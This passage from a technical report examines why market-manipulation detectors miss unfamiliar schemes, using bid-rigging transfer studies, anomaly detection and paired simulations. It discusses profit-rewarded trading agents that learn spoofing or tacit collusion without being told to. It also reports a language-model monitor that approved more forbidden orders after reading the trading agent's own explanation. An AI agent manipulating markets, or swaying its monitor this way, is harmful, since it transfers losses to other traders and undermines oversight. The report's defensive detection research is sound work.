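Developers of a supervised model supply labelled trading records instead of writing the conditions themselves. Training then adjusts the model so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Do and Putniņš (2023), for example, used a dataset of prosecuted cases to predict manipulative behaviour.

The difficulty is that these labels record whether a regulator identified the conduct, which is different from whether it was abuse. For a trading pattern $x$, and assuming that regulators never prosecute an innocent trader, the model learns

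$$P(\text{label} \mid x) = P(\text{abuse} \mid x) \times P(\text{detection} \mid \text{abuse}, x)$$

Suppose two patterns are equally likely to be abusive, but regulators find one much easier to prosecute. The numbers here are invented.

| | Easy to prosecute | Hard to prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in the training data | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Abusive episodes | 500 | 500 |
| Episodes labelled as abuse | 400 | 10 |
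| Score from a perfectly trained model | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The model gives the second pattern a score of 0.01 because it was trained on 490 abusive episodes marked as legitimate. Collecting a million more episodes in the same way would not change the score. The omission is also harder to spot than one in a rule, because an auditor can read a rule's conditions but can't see missing labels by inspecting a trained model.

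Patterns drawn from past cases can also be used in markets with no cases of their own. Comerton-Forde and Putnins (2011), in *Measuring closing price manipulation*, used prosecuted cases to build an index of how likely and how intense manipulation is. They suggest using it in the many markets where prosecution data are not readily available. That may be the best option there, but the index will work less well if manipulators in those markets behave differently from those who were prosecuted.

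### Treating unlisted days as unverified

One partial remedy is to stop assuming that unlabelled trading is legitimate. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) takes this approach with options on BANKNIFTY, an index of Indian bank shares. In July 2025, India's securities regulator alleged in an interim order that the trading firm Jane Street had moved the index to benefit its large options positions. The order, which is contested, identifies 18 days of alleged manipulation in 2023 and 2024.

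Chen and Hybinette's main detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary records. If it reconstructs a new record badly, the record is probably unusual. They trained it on data from 2022, which had no listed days, and used the eight listed days in 2023 to set the alert threshold. Past cases therefore influenced which records triggered alerts, even though the model had not trained on any labelled examples of abuse.

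Chen and Hybinette then tested the detector on 209 trading days in 2024, ten of which the regulator had listed. It flagged all ten, along with 31 unlisted days. If none of those 31 days involved manipulation, 10 of the 41 alerts would be correct, a precision of 24%. Chen and Hybinette treat the unlisted days as unverified, so they regard 24% as a minimum. That holds as long as the ten listed days did involve manipulation.

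The same uncertainty can make recall look too high. Suppose that manipulation really occurred on 5 of the 31 days with unlisted alerts and on 15 of the 168 days without an alert. Precision would rise to 37%, but recall would fall from 100% to 50%, because the detector would have found 15 of 30 manipulated days.

The list is probably incomplete. The regulator first picked the 30 most profitable days and examined those minute by minute, so a day with the same trading pattern but a smaller profit could have been missed. Profit was also only weakly related to how strongly the options market moved. The most profitable day ranked 28th out of 455 on Chen and Hybinette's measure of movement.

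The unlisted alerts had almost the same mix of contributing features as the listed days, with a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. This is weak evidence of manipulation, since there were only three features and any extreme day might produce a similar mix. The two highest-scoring unlisted alerts fell on 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's general election results moved the market.

The listed days may also share a simpler feature, the day of the week. The six listed 2024 dates that the paper mentions individually were all Wednesdays, when weekly options on this index expired at the time. If the other four were also Wednesdays, a rule that flagged every Wednesday would have caught all ten days with about 42 alerts, almost matching the autoencoder. The autoencoder also flagged Tuesday 4 June, so it did something different, but comparing it with the Wednesday rule would show how much it adds.

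Chen and Hybinette also tested whether the pattern carried over to *SEC v. Patel*, a 2026 case about alleged pump and dumps in thinly traded US shares. The speed of price changes, which was closest to the measure they had used in the Indian case, ranked the days of alleged manipulation little better than chance. A score based on the shape of a rise and rapid fall did much better, ranking a randomly chosen day of alleged manipulation above a randomly chosen comparison day 91% of the time for one share and 81% for the other. A general description of a scheme may therefore transfer to a new market even if the original measurements don't, but both cases involved a rise followed by a fall.

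### Creating examples of known schemes

When there are too few real cases, researchers can train models without labels or create their own examples. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) trains without labels because regulatory cases provide so little information. *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (2023) used market data with no spoofing labels, so the researchers inserted artificial orders in two known forms, a single large false order and several false orders at different prices. Their measure reacted similarly to both. This shows that it can recognise the inserted patterns, but not how it would respond to a different scheme.

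Another drawback of inserting orders into historical data is that other traders can't react to them. Byrd describes an earlier study by Cao and colleagues that added spoofing sequences to the records of four shares and trained detectors to find them. A real spoofing order works by changing what other traders do, and those changes would be missing from the records, so Byrd simulated the whole market instead. Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia (2024), in *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques*, also trained a detector in an artificial market before applying it to order books from the Euronext exchange. The detector's results were sensitive to the training data.

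In slides from a project involving CERN, the particle physics laboratory, researchers propose testing a manipulation detector by spoofing in a simulation. They say that testing on proven cases biases the check towards existing work, and that spoofing a real market to create labels isn't feasible.

Simulation gives researchers as many reliably labelled examples as they want. But if they program the simulated manipulators to follow known schemes, the examples will contain only those schemes. For example, all the spoofing in the training data for Byrd's recogniser came from hand-written strategies.

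### Why recall on past cases can be misleading

Suppose there are $N$ cases of abuse in a market, and a share $K$ of them follow known types. A detector catches a proportion $r_{\text{known}}$ of the known types and $r_{\text{other}}$ of the rest. The number it catches is

$$KN\,r_{\text{known}} + (1-K)N\,r_{\text{other}}$$

Dividing by $N$ gives the detector's true recall:

$$\text{true recall} = K\,r_{\text{known}} + (1-K)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

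With invented values of $r_{\text{known}} = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{other}} = 0.05$, the results are:

| Share of abuse that follows known types | Recall on past cases | True recall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.475 |

A test set of past cases contains only known types, so it gives 0.9 in both markets. The amount by which it overstates recall is

$$r_{\text{known}} - \text{true recall} = (1-K)(r_{\text{known}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

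If learning agents made unfamiliar abuse more common, $K$ would fall and the overstatement would grow. The firm can't work out $K$ by counting its cases, because unfamiliar abuse is missing from them.

The test may also overstate recall on the known types, because prosecuted cases are probably easier to detect than similar conduct that escaped prosecution. If the detector caught only 60% of all abuse of known types, true recall in the second market would be 32.5%.

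When half of all abuse is unfamiliar, raising recall by five percentage points has the same effect on true recall whether the gain is on known or unfamiliar types. But a test on past cases would detect only the improvement on known types, so a team judged by that test has little reason to work on unfamiliar ones. Neela plans to validate the AIMM-X monitoring tool partly against published enforcement actions, which would be useful but would measure recall only on the kinds of abuse that regulators already prosecute.

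The bias can reinforce itself when firms use confirmed alerts to update their detectors. A detector built from past cases mostly leads investigators to similar conduct, which then supplies the next set of cases. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found some evidence that regulators focus their efforts this way. Even after allowing for how unusual the trading looked, detection was more likely where known risk factors made manipulation more likely. Focusing on these situations uses a limited budget well, but it produces few examples of unfamiliar kinds of manipulation.

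### Records that omit part of the scheme

A detector can't use information missing from its records. If manipulation and honest trading look identical in those records, even the most sophisticated detector must give them the same score.

The regulator alleged that Jane Street sold heavily in the last hour of 10 July 2024, one of the days in the Indian order, to influence the settlement price. The index barely moved during that hour, and three of the seven detectors that Chen and Hybinette compared in their main test missed the day. Public prices couldn't show the rise that the alleged selling may have prevented. The regulator's data identified each trader and showed that Jane Street accounted for more than 35% of the market's trading in futures on the index's component shares.

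Some researchers have only anonymous order data, so they can't tell whether two orders came from the same trader. Brogaard and colleagues had trader identifiers, but their conditions match the false and genuine orders only when both carry the same identifier. The conditions would therefore miss a trader who placed the orders through two accounts.

A spoofer can also place the genuine order in one market and the false order in another, which Stenfors (2022) and co-authors describe as cross-market spoofing. Later work by Stenfors and colleagues lists real cases of manipulation across related products, including spoofing by NatWest in US Treasury bonds and futures. They consider such manipulation very hard to detect without a whistle-blower, partly because there are so many combinations to check. A group of 100 related products contains 4,950 pairs, and a scheme can involve three or more products.

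Surveillance companies sell tools for these problems. The Trading Technologies guide includes models for detecting spoofing across products and spoofing by several traders together. But a tool can only connect records its user has. Trading Technologies points out that when products trade on different exchanges, the exchanges' regulators have to share information, and not all cooperate.

Some of the relevant evidence isn't in trading records. For example, a detector with access only to the order book would miss the outside holding behind Shearer and Rauterberg's benchmark manipulation and the social media posts from one of Byrd's agents.

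### Signs chosen to prove human intent

Cases also influence which signs a detector uses. The *National Law Review* lists five signs that regulators look for in spoofing: the size of the orders, the imbalance between the two sides of the book, orders at several price levels, how long the orders stay in the book, and the proportion the trader cancels. Intent matters in practice even in Britain, where the law also covers conduct based on its effects. *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations* (Leonard, Haas and Pegden, 2024) explains how the British regulator infers intent from patterns in orders and trades. Trading Technologies describes its model for detecting manipulation at the close as an attempt to "capture intent of manipulation" through unusual activity.

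The need to prove intent can affect the labels too. The SEC's list of alleged manipulation dates in *SEC v. Patel* starts on the day the defendant's broker sent a warning. The complaint describes an earlier episode in detail, but that episode isn't on the list. The SEC may have started there because intent is easier to prove after a warning. A model trained on the list would treat the earlier episode as legitimate.

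These signs fit a human spoofer, who doesn't want the false order to trade and so cancels it quickly. An agent rewarded for profit has no such aversion, and it only has to learn that a large bid is followed by better selling prices. If the occasional purchase costs less than the bid earns, the agent might leave the bid in place longer and sometimes let it trade. Its record would then look more like a market maker's, and any bids that traded would fail the first of Brogaard and colleagues' conditions. Trading Technologies' software, according to the company's *Spoofing* page, uses one model to score manual or mixed trading and another to score purely automated trading. But this distinction is based on how the orders reached the market, so the software would put a program written to spoof in the same category as one that had learned to do so.

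## How detectors perform on behaviour they were not built from

Most published tests check a detector on new examples of the kinds of manipulation its developers had in mind. Studies that test a detector in another country or on another kind of scheme better indicate how it would perform on unfamiliar conduct, and detectors often perform worse in these studies.

### New examples of familiar types

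In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on simulated trading records with five types of manipulation. Each question showed one marked order or trade, with up to four records on either side. The detector had to decide whether the marked record was part of a manipulation, which was true of half the 900 marked records.

One detector was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model trained on 900 other labelled records. Another applied fixed rules. The rest were four language models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), which received written descriptions of the manipulation but no labelled examples. Every detector therefore used some form of information about the five types.

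The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| F1 score (%) | Logistic regression | Fixed rules | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash trading (trading with oneself) | 81.3 | 76.4 | 66.7–73.4 |
| Spoofing | 100.0 | 83.4 | 74.9–83.5 |
| Pump and dump | 76.8 | 51.8 | 36.6–71.4 |
| Churning (repeated buying and selling) | 88.0 | 85.3 | 65.2–80.0 |
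| Marking the close | 100.0 | 53.1 | 52.5–70.5 |
| All types | 89.2 | 70.0 | 60.6–70.9 |

Most of these scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the records were manipulation. A detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%. Two of the language models had overall F1 scores below that, and the fixed rules scored only slightly above it. Kimi K3, the language model with the highest F1 score, had a recall of 92% but a precision of only 60%, so it too flagged most of the records.

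The logistic regression did much better, but its perfect score on marking the close is a little suspicious. That label depended on how near a record was to the end of a trading period, and the detectors couldn't see where the periods ended. The regression presumably relied on other patterns in the simulated records, which a real trader or a learning agent might not reproduce.

The language models also relied on clues that might not exist in a real market. When Luo and colleagues replaced account names that hinted at each account's role with neutral ones, F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, although the trades were the same. Rewording the instructions also changed some scores by up to 8 points.

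In principle, a language model might recognise a scheme that no one had described to it, because it was trained on a wide range of text about markets and needs no labelled examples. This benchmark doesn't test that ability, since the instructions described all five types.

A related experiment suggests caution about letting such a model read a trading agent's explanation of its orders. The language models judged whether another AI agent's orders complied with the simulation's trading rules. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of 128 forbidden orders when it saw only the rules, the trading account and the order. It approved 19 when it also saw the agent's explanation, and 2 when the researchers added an instruction to check explicitly. The effect was clear only for Claude Fable, and the orders it wrongly approved broke limits on holdings and borrowing, not rules against manipulation.

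A detector can also miss familiar conduct because of how it combines evidence. *AIMM* (Neela, 2025) describes a predecessor of the AIMM-X monitoring tool. The earlier tool gives each stock a daily score between 0 and 1, based on a weighted average of five signs: the number of social media posts, their tone, automated accounts, coordinated posting and unusual trading. Neela tested it on 33 stock-days, of which only three were labelled as manipulation, involving GameStop, BlackBerry and AMC in 2021. The tool missed all three because they scored 0.46, 0.42 and 0.38, below the default alert threshold of 0.5.

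The score was a weighted average in which no sign had a weight above 0.25, so a scheme that showed only one sign, however strongly, could score at most 0.25, half of what an alert required. Posts about GameStop looked strongly coordinated, but trading in the stock was still calm, which lowered the score.

Three cases can't establish much about recall, since a detector that caught 63% of such cases in the long run would still miss all three about 5% of the time. The social media data were synthetic, and Neela chose the weights knowing about the GameStop episode. The reported results also conflict, because all three scores are above 0.3 but the paper reports only one detection at that threshold. All three cases were of one type, so the test doesn't show how the detector performs on others. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026), the paper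 on AIMM-X, acknowledges that a tool designed to find coordinated attention may not detect manipulation carried out through orders.

### Moving a cartel detector to another country

Bid-rigging researchers have tested more directly how well detectors transfer. In bid rigging, firms competing for a public contract secretly agree which of them will win, and the others submit higher bids for show. These firms communicate, unlike colluding learning agents, but detectors of bid rigging face a similar problem because each cartel operates under local rules and habits that the next may not share.

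These detectors use screens, which are statistics describing the bids in one tender (a competition for a contract). A common screen is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. It tends to be low when firms rig bids, because the losing bids cluster together.

Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022), in *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*, trained detectors on Swiss tenders and tested them on tenders from Okinawa, Japan, then did the reverse, so each detector was tested on the same offence in a new country. They compared a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with an ensemble that combines several different methods. In the table, the first figure is the share of rigged tenders caught and the second is the share of competitive tenders wrongly flagged.

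| Training data | Test data | Screens | Random forest | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okinawa | Okinawa | Original | 85%, 8% | 90%, 12% |
| Switzerland | Okinawa | Original | 47%, 26% | 93%, 20% |
| Switzerland | Okinawa | Centred | 41%, 8% | 90%, 10% |
| Okinawa | Switzerland | Original | 42%, 24% | 84%, 13% |
| Okinawa | Switzerland | Centred | 74%, 14% | 85%, 14% |

The random forest caught fewer than half of the rigged tenders in the new country. The ensemble kept its recall, but when trained on Swiss data it wrongly flagged 20% of competitive tenders in Okinawa, compared with 12% when trained on local data. A detector that transfers badly may therefore produce more false alerts instead of missing more cases.

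Local procurement rules explain part of this. Okinawa's government told bidders the highest price it would accept, or its own cost estimate, so bids bunched together even without a cartel. The coefficient of variation of bids averaged 4.59 for competitive tenders in Okinawa and 3.42 for rigged ones in Switzerland. A detector trained on Okinawan tenders could easily mistake a rigged Swiss tender for a competitive one.

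The same difference would lead a detector trained in Switzerland to flag honest tenders in Okinawa, as the ensemble did. It doesn't explain why the random forest missed so many rigged tenders there. That result deserves less weight than the others because the paper's text contradicts its table.

Huber and colleagues subtracted each country's average from the screens to allow for local differences. The ensemble then caught 90% of rigged tenders in Okinawa and wrongly flagged only 10% of competitive ones. The random forest improved in Switzerland but not in Okinawa. So some knowledge of a scheme can transfer if the detector measures departures from local conditions. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), which applies such methods to railway contracts, still advises using detectors trained on foreign data "only with great reluctance".

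### A cartel that left the bids looking normal

*Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) uses a neural network that links tenders that share many bidders, so that evidence from one tender affects the scores of similar ones. The researchers trained it on all but one market, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each market. Average accuracy across eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa was 91%.

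That figure is probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose the network's settings by comparing results on the left-out markets, and average accuracy ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the settings. Also, when they left out one Okinawan market, the training data still included three others with some of the same firms.

The researchers then added markets in Finland, Sweden and Brazil, each the only one from its country. They also tested a network trained on all eleven markets on school milk contracts in Ohio. Pooling the reported counts by country gives these results:

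| Market left out of training | Others from that country in training? | Rigged tenders caught | Competitive tenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okinawa, four markets in turn | Yes | 95% | 18% |
| Switzerland, four markets in turn | Yes | 83% | 5% |
| Finland | No | 82% | 32% |
| Sweden | No | 71% | 28% |
| Brazil | No | 50% | 22% |
| Ohio milk | No | 22% | 27% |

Average accuracy was 71% in Finland, Sweden and Brazil, compared with 89% in the Swiss and Okinawan markets in the same experiment. The Brazilian result rests on only 32 rigged tenders. Sweden had a mix of local arrangements, including payments to stay out of the market and exchanges of information, which may have left a weaker pattern than a single organised cartel would.

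In Ohio, the detector caught 44 of 200 rigged tenders and flagged competitive tenders slightly more often than rigged ones, so it was no better than guessing. The cartel's members protected one another's existing customers by bidding high or not bidding at all. A firm that doesn't bid leaves nothing to measure, and most of these tenders had only three bids. The contracts were for milk, but the training data came from construction, so the test can't separate the effect of a new kind of collusion from that of a new industry.

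More training data might not have helped much, because Imhof and colleagues found no clear difference between the screens for rigged and competitive tenders in Ohio. The same could happen with trading agents that collude by not placing orders, because those orders never appear in the record.

Smaller variations in a scheme can also reduce accuracy. Imhof and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy was 84% for cartels that included every bidder, but 61–77% when similar methods were applied to cartels bidding against honest outsiders. Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025), in *Public procurement cartels*, report 97% accuracy when training and testing on a single cartel, and 70–84% across several countries and types of cartel. The OECD concludes that no single screen can identify every violation, so authorities need different screens for different kinds of conduct.

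### Leaving a type of manipulation out of training

The most direct test would be to train a detector on some types of manipulation and run it on another. Studies of market manipulation seem to do this rarely, if at all. Someone could do it with the benchmark from Luo and colleagues by training the logistic regression on four of its five types and testing it on the fifth.

Chen and Hybinette's study of Indian index options came close to testing a detector on behaviour it was not built from. The regulator attributed 15 of its 18 listed days to a strategy of pushing the index one way and then letting it reverse, and the other three to sustained trading in the last hour to influence the settlement price. The researchers designed their main measurement for the reversal strategy. It tracks how quickly an option's delta, its sensitivity to the index, changes from minute to minute.

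The 2024 test data contained eight listed days of the reversal strategy and two of the closing strategy. Counting each of the seven detectors on each day gives these totals:

| Strategy | Checks | Misses | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 56 | 4 | 7% |
| Closing | 14 | 5 | 36% |

The detectors did worse on the closing strategy, which the measurement was not designed for, but two days are too few to support a general estimate. The strategy was also not completely new, since one example fell in the 2023 data that the researchers used to set alert thresholds. Two of the seven detectors flagged every listed day, including both closing days.

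Simulation studies have found that detectors can miss altered forms of manipulation but improve after retraining on them. Retraining is possible only after someone has discovered the altered form, so it doesn't help find the first case.

### Learning normal trading instead of known abuse

Anomaly detection offers one way to find that first case. Instead of learning what manipulation looks like, the detector learns what trading normally looks like and flags departures. For the autoencoder in the Indian study, a record's anomaly score is the size of the error between the record $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

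$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{with an alert if } s(x) > \tau$$

A firm might set the threshold $\tau$ so that only 1% of ordinary records exceed it. Another method, the isolation forest, splits the data at random points and picks out records that end up alone after very few splits.

Neither method needs labelled examples of manipulation, which *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model* (2021) describes as a major advantage. The paper also warns that grouping records by similarity can lose the order of events, which is essential for recognising spoofing.

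The Indian autoencoder's results are encouraging because it flagged all ten listed days in the test year without training on any labelled abuse. It might also flag a new scheme invented by a trading agent, if the scheme caused equally unusual price movements.

In a larger test, described in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) inserted artificial spoofing into Nasdaq order records from a day with no reported manipulation. Detectors trained only on the normal records typically caught a little over 70% of the manipulated orders.

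Lin and Yang also compared spoofing at a single price level with spoofing spread over five levels. The detectors in this comparison mostly used measurements of activity at the best bid and ask, which earlier work had developed for the single-level form. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of performance, fell for five of six models, from an average of 0.29 to 0.22. They conclude that the spread-out form is harder to detect.

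This is less certain because another measure, the chance that a manipulated order ranks above a normal one, rose slightly for five of the six models. The precision-recall measure also depends on how common manipulated orders are in the test data, so a difference in their share could explain some of the fall.

Lin and Yang then gave the detectors 388 labelled examples of manipulated orders, about 0.03% of the training data. With the best model, recall rose from 73% to 95% and precision from 24% to 40%. They also changed the model, so these gains may not all come from the examples. In a separate comparison, the examples and a new training objective together raised the precision-recall measure from 0.25 to 0.47, and a better way of encoding the order book raised it further to 0.68.

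A few hundred examples were therefore very valuable, but the training and test cases used the same kind of spoofing. The experiment doesn't show whether those examples would make the detector better or worse at finding a different scheme. A firm could reduce the risk of missing one by running a detector trained on known cases alongside one trained only on normal trading.

An anomaly detector still depends on which measurements its designers choose, and a scheme that affects none of them will look normal.

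### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a firm monitors 40,000 accounts for 250 trading days, which makes 10 million account-days. One in 10,000 involves abuse, so there are 1,000 abusive account-days. The detector has a recall of 80% and raises a false alert on 1% of legitimate account-days:

$$\text{true alerts} = 1{,}000 \times 0.8 = 800$$

$$\text{false alerts} = 9{,}999{,}000 \times 0.01 = 99{,}990$$

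Only about 0.8% of the alerts are correct, or one in 126. A 1% false-alert rate sounds low, but legitimate account-days outnumber abusive ones by almost 10,000 to one. Even perfect recall would raise the share of correct alerts to only 1%. Reducing false alerts matters much more:

| False-alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 9,999 | 7.4% |
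| 0.01% | 800 | 1,000 | 44% |

The last two rows are optimistic because they keep recall at 80%, although a stricter threshold would usually lower it.

At ten minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts in the first row would take about 16,800 hours, or roughly ten full-time analysts for a year. A large firm could afford that, but ten minutes is little time to understand a scheme nobody has seen before. If 50 of the 1,000 abusive account-days involved an unfamiliar scheme and the detector caught 40 of them, about one alert in 2,500 would involve such a scheme. Many analysts would probably dismiss it as another harmless oddity.

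Published precision figures often hide this problem because the test data contain far more abuse than a market is likely to. In the test by Lin and Yang, 5% of orders were manipulated. Their best detector had a precision of 40%, which implies that it flagged about 7.5% of normal orders. If only one order in 10,000 were manipulated, only about one in 800 of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

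Real datasets can be even more imbalanced. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection for Finding Fraud in the Futures Market* (2023) uses a month of order-book data for one futures product, with 293 labelled anomalies among 5,220,091 records, or about one in 17,800. The unlabelled records may contain more anomalies.

Anomaly detection is especially prone to false alerts because unusual trading is often innocent. News, election results and expiring options can produce extreme records. Chen and Hybinette tried to allow for this by giving their detector separate baselines for calm and volatile markets. One version reduced alert days from 41 to 26, but it caught only seven of the ten listed days.

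Firms can manage the workload better by ranking alerts and reviewing the highest scores first. They can also look for accounts that keep triggering alerts, since an agent that has learned a manipulative policy is likely to repeat it. This would be less useful for ruling out honest traders whose business is unusual, because they will also look unusual every day.

### When harmful conduct looks normal

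Lower false-alert rates would not help detect conduct that never looks unusual. The price effect of a small round trip can be indistinguishable from ordinary price changes, and each order in it may have a common size and price. The harm comes from the sequence, so a detector that scores orders one at a time misses it. Scoring longer sequences might reveal a pattern, but there are many more possible sequences than orders, and honest traders often produce rare ones.

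Collusion is even harder to detect when traders collude by placing smaller orders. In one example from the simulated market that Dou and colleagues studied, competing speculators would each buy about 167 units, and colluding ones about 146. A detector might notice the smaller orders if only one pair of firms behaved this way, but if many firms ran similar agents, it would learn to treat those orders as normal.

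Suppose, generously, that the detector can compare orders placed in identical circumstances, and that order sizes in each group have a standard deviation of 7 units (an invented figure). The table shows how far a typical order is from the market average, in standard deviations of all orders.

| Share of firms holding back | Average order | A firm holding back | A competing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
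| Almost none | 167 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 165 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| 50% | 157 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| 90% | 148 | −0.2 | +2.0 |

The detector looks for rare behaviour, so a firm that holds back from competing stands out when almost no others do. If 90% of firms hold back, the one that still competes stands out instead. The detector would be working correctly but would direct analysts to the wrong firm.

According to Huber and colleagues, Japan's competition authority found that firms in Okinawa had coordinated bids in 94% of civil engineering tenders and 98% of building tenders in the highest class of construction contract. An anomaly detector trained on those tenders would have learned that rigged bids were normal. Centring the screens has the same weakness, because subtracting the market average makes rigged tenders look ordinary when nearly every tender is rigged.

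A firm could keep a baseline from before learning agents became common and compare current trading with it. This might reveal a gradual market-wide change that a regularly updated detector would come to classify as normal. But spreads, order sizes and trading speeds also change for innocent reasons, so the comparison will flag more legitimate trading as the baseline ages.

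## Tests that measure effects on the market

A tester with a simulated market can run the same trading day with and without the agent and measure what changes, which makes it possible to look for harm without describing a scheme in advance. On a real exchange, nobody can observe the same day without the agent. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, points out that misleading orders make the volume-weighted midprice more volatile, but that there is no clear way to establish how volatile it would have been without them.

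### Running the same market twice

A paired run consists of two simulations, one with the agent under test and the other with a reference trader in its place. The tester keeps the random events the same in both simulations: the news about the asset's value, the times at which traders arrive and each trader's own reasons for trading. The other traders also follow the same rules in both, so they behave differently only if the agent and the reference trader affect them differently.

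In this invented example, the agent and the reference trader both have to sell 100 shares during the session. The table gives the average market price in four pairs.

| Pair | With reference trader | With agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.40 | 98.52 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 103.10 | 103.19 | +0.09 |
| 3 | 100.70 | 100.84 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 96.20 | 96.29 | +0.09 |

News moves the price by several dollars from one pair to the next, but the agent raises it by 9 to 14 cents every time. If $Y_A$ is the price with the agent and $Y_R$ the price with the reference trader, then

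$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_A - Y_R) = \mathrm{Var}(Y_A) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_R) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_A, Y_R)$$

Shared news makes the covariance almost as large as the variances, so most of the noise cancels. The average difference is 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.012. Without pairing, the tester would need roughly 118,000 runs of each kind for the same precision. Four pairs are too few to estimate the standard error reliably, though, and a real test would use thousands.

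Each trader and each source of news needs its own random sequence, started from the same seed in both runs. If they all share one sequence, the agent's orders can cause another trader to draw one extra random number, which shifts all the later draws, and the runs no longer share their events. Even with separate sequences, one changed order can alter who trades with whom for the rest of the session. To measure how much this matters, the tester can compare the reference trader with a copy of itself that acts a moment later. An agent's effect should be clearly larger than the effect of that harmless delay.

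Besides prices and other traders' gains, the tester can measure price accuracy, because a simulator knows what the asset is worth. Wang and colleagues use the root-mean-squared deviation between the price $p_i$ of each trade and an estimate $v_i$ of the asset's value:

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - v_i)^2}$$

Two trades at 99.90 and 100.10 in an asset worth 100 give an RMSD of 0.10. If the agent raises both prices by 0.11, the RMSD rises to about 0.15. If the asset had been worth 100.11, the same price rise would have made the prices more accurate.

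### Measuring the effects of a false bid

Wang and colleagues ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each set of market conditions. In one run of each pair, a spoofer kept a bid for 200 units just below the best bid, starting a tenth of the way through the session. It reacted instantly to changes in the order book, so its bid never traded. Prices rose in every market where some traders read the book. The rise was larger with 28 traders than with 65, and it tended to shrink late in the session as traders learned more about the asset's final value.

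The table shows how the spoofer changed other traders' combined gains, averaged over the different market conditions.

| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Traders who read the book | −184 | −238 |
| Traders who ignore the book | +19 | +40 |
| All traders | −165 | −198 |
| Largest possible gains from trade | 18,389 | 43,526 |

The traders who ignored the order book did better because they could sell to book readers at higher prices. A tester who measured only total gains would find a loss of less than 1% of the possible gains and miss the transfer from book readers to the other traders. The spoofer earned nothing because it never traded, so a test based only on its profit would have missed the harm.

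The choice of reference trader also matters. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues compared markets with and without a spoofer at nine levels of liquidity, averaging the results over 40,000 simulations. Their spoofer posted the same kind of false bid, along with a genuine offer to sell one unit. Three versions of the spoofer differed only in how they priced that offer. The simplest priced it one tick (the smallest price step) above the asset's estimated value, another used the markup that had worked best in a search, and the third learned its markup through reinforcement learning. The false bid was built into all three, so none of them had to discover spoofing.

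The simplest spoofer lowered the average midprice, and book readers generally gained when it was present, except in the least liquid markets. It offered to sell at such low prices that the benefit outweighed the damage from its false bid. The other two versions asked higher prices and generally left book readers worse off.

The simplest spoofer appears to help the market on these measures, although it posted the same false bid as the others. Gu and colleagues compared a market containing this spoofer with one without it, so their figures combine the effect of the false bid with the effect of an additional seller. A tester could isolate the effect of the false bid by comparing the spoofer with a trader that makes the same genuine offers but posts no false bid.

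### Where the profit comes from

A tester can also break down the agent's profit. Suppose the agent earns $T$ from its trades and has an outside holding of $h$ units that pays out on a benchmark. The holding would have changed in value anyway, so the relevant gain is the difference from the reference run:

$$\text{profit} = T + h\,(b_{\text{agent}} - b_{\text{reference}})$$

Here $b$ is the benchmark's value in each run. The tester then repeats the run but stops the other traders from using the agent's orders or trades as information when they set their own prices. They can still trade with the agent, because otherwise even an honest market maker would lose its whole profit.

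These dollar amounts are invented:

| | Trades | Linked holdings | Total | Total without reactions | Profit that vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest market maker | 300 | 0 | 300 | 280 | 20 |
| Spoofer | 300 | 0 | 300 | 40 | 260 |
| Benchmark manipulator | −50 | 1,000 | 950 | 650 | 300 |

The market maker and the spoofer earn the same amount from their trades, but most of the spoofer's profit depends on misleading other traders. The benchmark manipulator loses money on its trades, so a search for suspiciously profitable trading would miss it. It makes a profit of 950 dollars once its linked holdings are included. Most of that profit remains when others stop reacting, because its purchases use up the cheapest offers and raise the closing price directly.

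The tester can check whether the holding explains the trades by reversing it, so that the agent gains when the benchmark falls. An agent with an independent reason to buy would keep buying, while a benchmark manipulator would start selling. If the agent doesn't observe its outside holding, the tester has to retrain it with the reversed holding. The tester also has to know about every holding the firm wants the agent to benefit, including those managed by another desk.

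The same method can expose the round trip that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied, although its individual orders look ordinary. With full information, the two-speed version was expected to gain about 0.00104. If the trades had no lasting effect on the price, the same orders would lose about 0.00128, so the profit depends entirely on that effect.

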